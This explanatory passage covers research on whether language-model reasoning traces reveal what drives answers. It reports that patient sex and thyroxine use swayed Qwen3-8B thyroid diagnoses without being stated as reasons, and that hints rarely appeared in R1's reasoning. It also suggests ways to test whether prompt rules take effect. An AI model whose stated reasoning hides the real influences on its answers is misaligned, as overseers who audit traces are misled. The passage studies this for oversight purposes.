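Bürger and colleagues tested this limit on difficult classification problems. In one, Qwen3-8B had to use a patient's record to choose among ten thyroid conditions. They removed one fact at a time, sampled about 1,000 traces with and without it, and measured how often the diagnosis was correct. To make sure the trace was necessary, they kept only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of diagnosing correctly without one.

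The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, and an entry about possible use of the hormone thyroxine influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never presented either fact as a reason. These percentages are averages over patients for whom the fact clearly mattered, so they would be lower across all patients. The experiments also used fairly small models, with at most 31 billion parameters.

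Most of the fact's influence on the answer must have passed through the written reasoning, even though a reader wouldn't have found it there. The researchers kept a trace written without the fact, added the fact to the prompt, and had the model answer, which measured how much the fact mattered only at the answer stage. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for thyroxine. Perhaps the fact slightly changed many reasoning steps that were mainly about something else.

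Bürger and colleagues suggest that an influence becomes readable when the model must devote a long run of steps to it. If so, some guidelines should be easier to trace than others. A model can cancel two "not"s in a single step without writing anything about the rule. Following a guideline to update every position after each of twenty swaps takes a lot of bookkeeping, and a model that can't do it internally has to write it down.

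### When a model quotes your rule back

When a rule from the prompt appears in a model's reasoning, it shows only that the model repeated the rule. Bürger and colleagues had to separate the facts a model used in its reasoning from those it merely restated, because models often begin by listing everything they know about the patient.

Whether this matters depends on what the person needs to know. To find out whether a particular answer is right, they can check the steps, because a valid derivation proves that the logical expression is False, whatever led the model to write it.

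Developers can test whether a rule will govern a model's later answers by asking questions where following the rule changes the answer. Suppose a company tells a model to refuse refunds after 30 days. Requests made after 10 days are a poor test, because the model would probably approve them without the rule. Requests made after 40 days are more informative, especially if the model starts approving them when the limit in the prompt is changed to 60 days.

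Rules about what to ignore need a different check. If a prompt tells a model not to consider a patient's sex, and the model repeats this rule in its trace and never mentions sex again, the thyroid results show that sex could still have affected the diagnosis. A tester can find out by changing the patient's sex in otherwise identical records where it has no medical bearing, and comparing the diagnoses over many runs.

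A rule that doesn't appear in the rationale may still have had an effect. Helpful hints rarely appeared in R1's stated reasoning, and Van Deventer and colleagues found that instructions about the trace changed word probabilities even when the model didn't visibly follow them. A rule that never appears in the rationale is therefore worth testing before it is deleted, by running the same questions without it.
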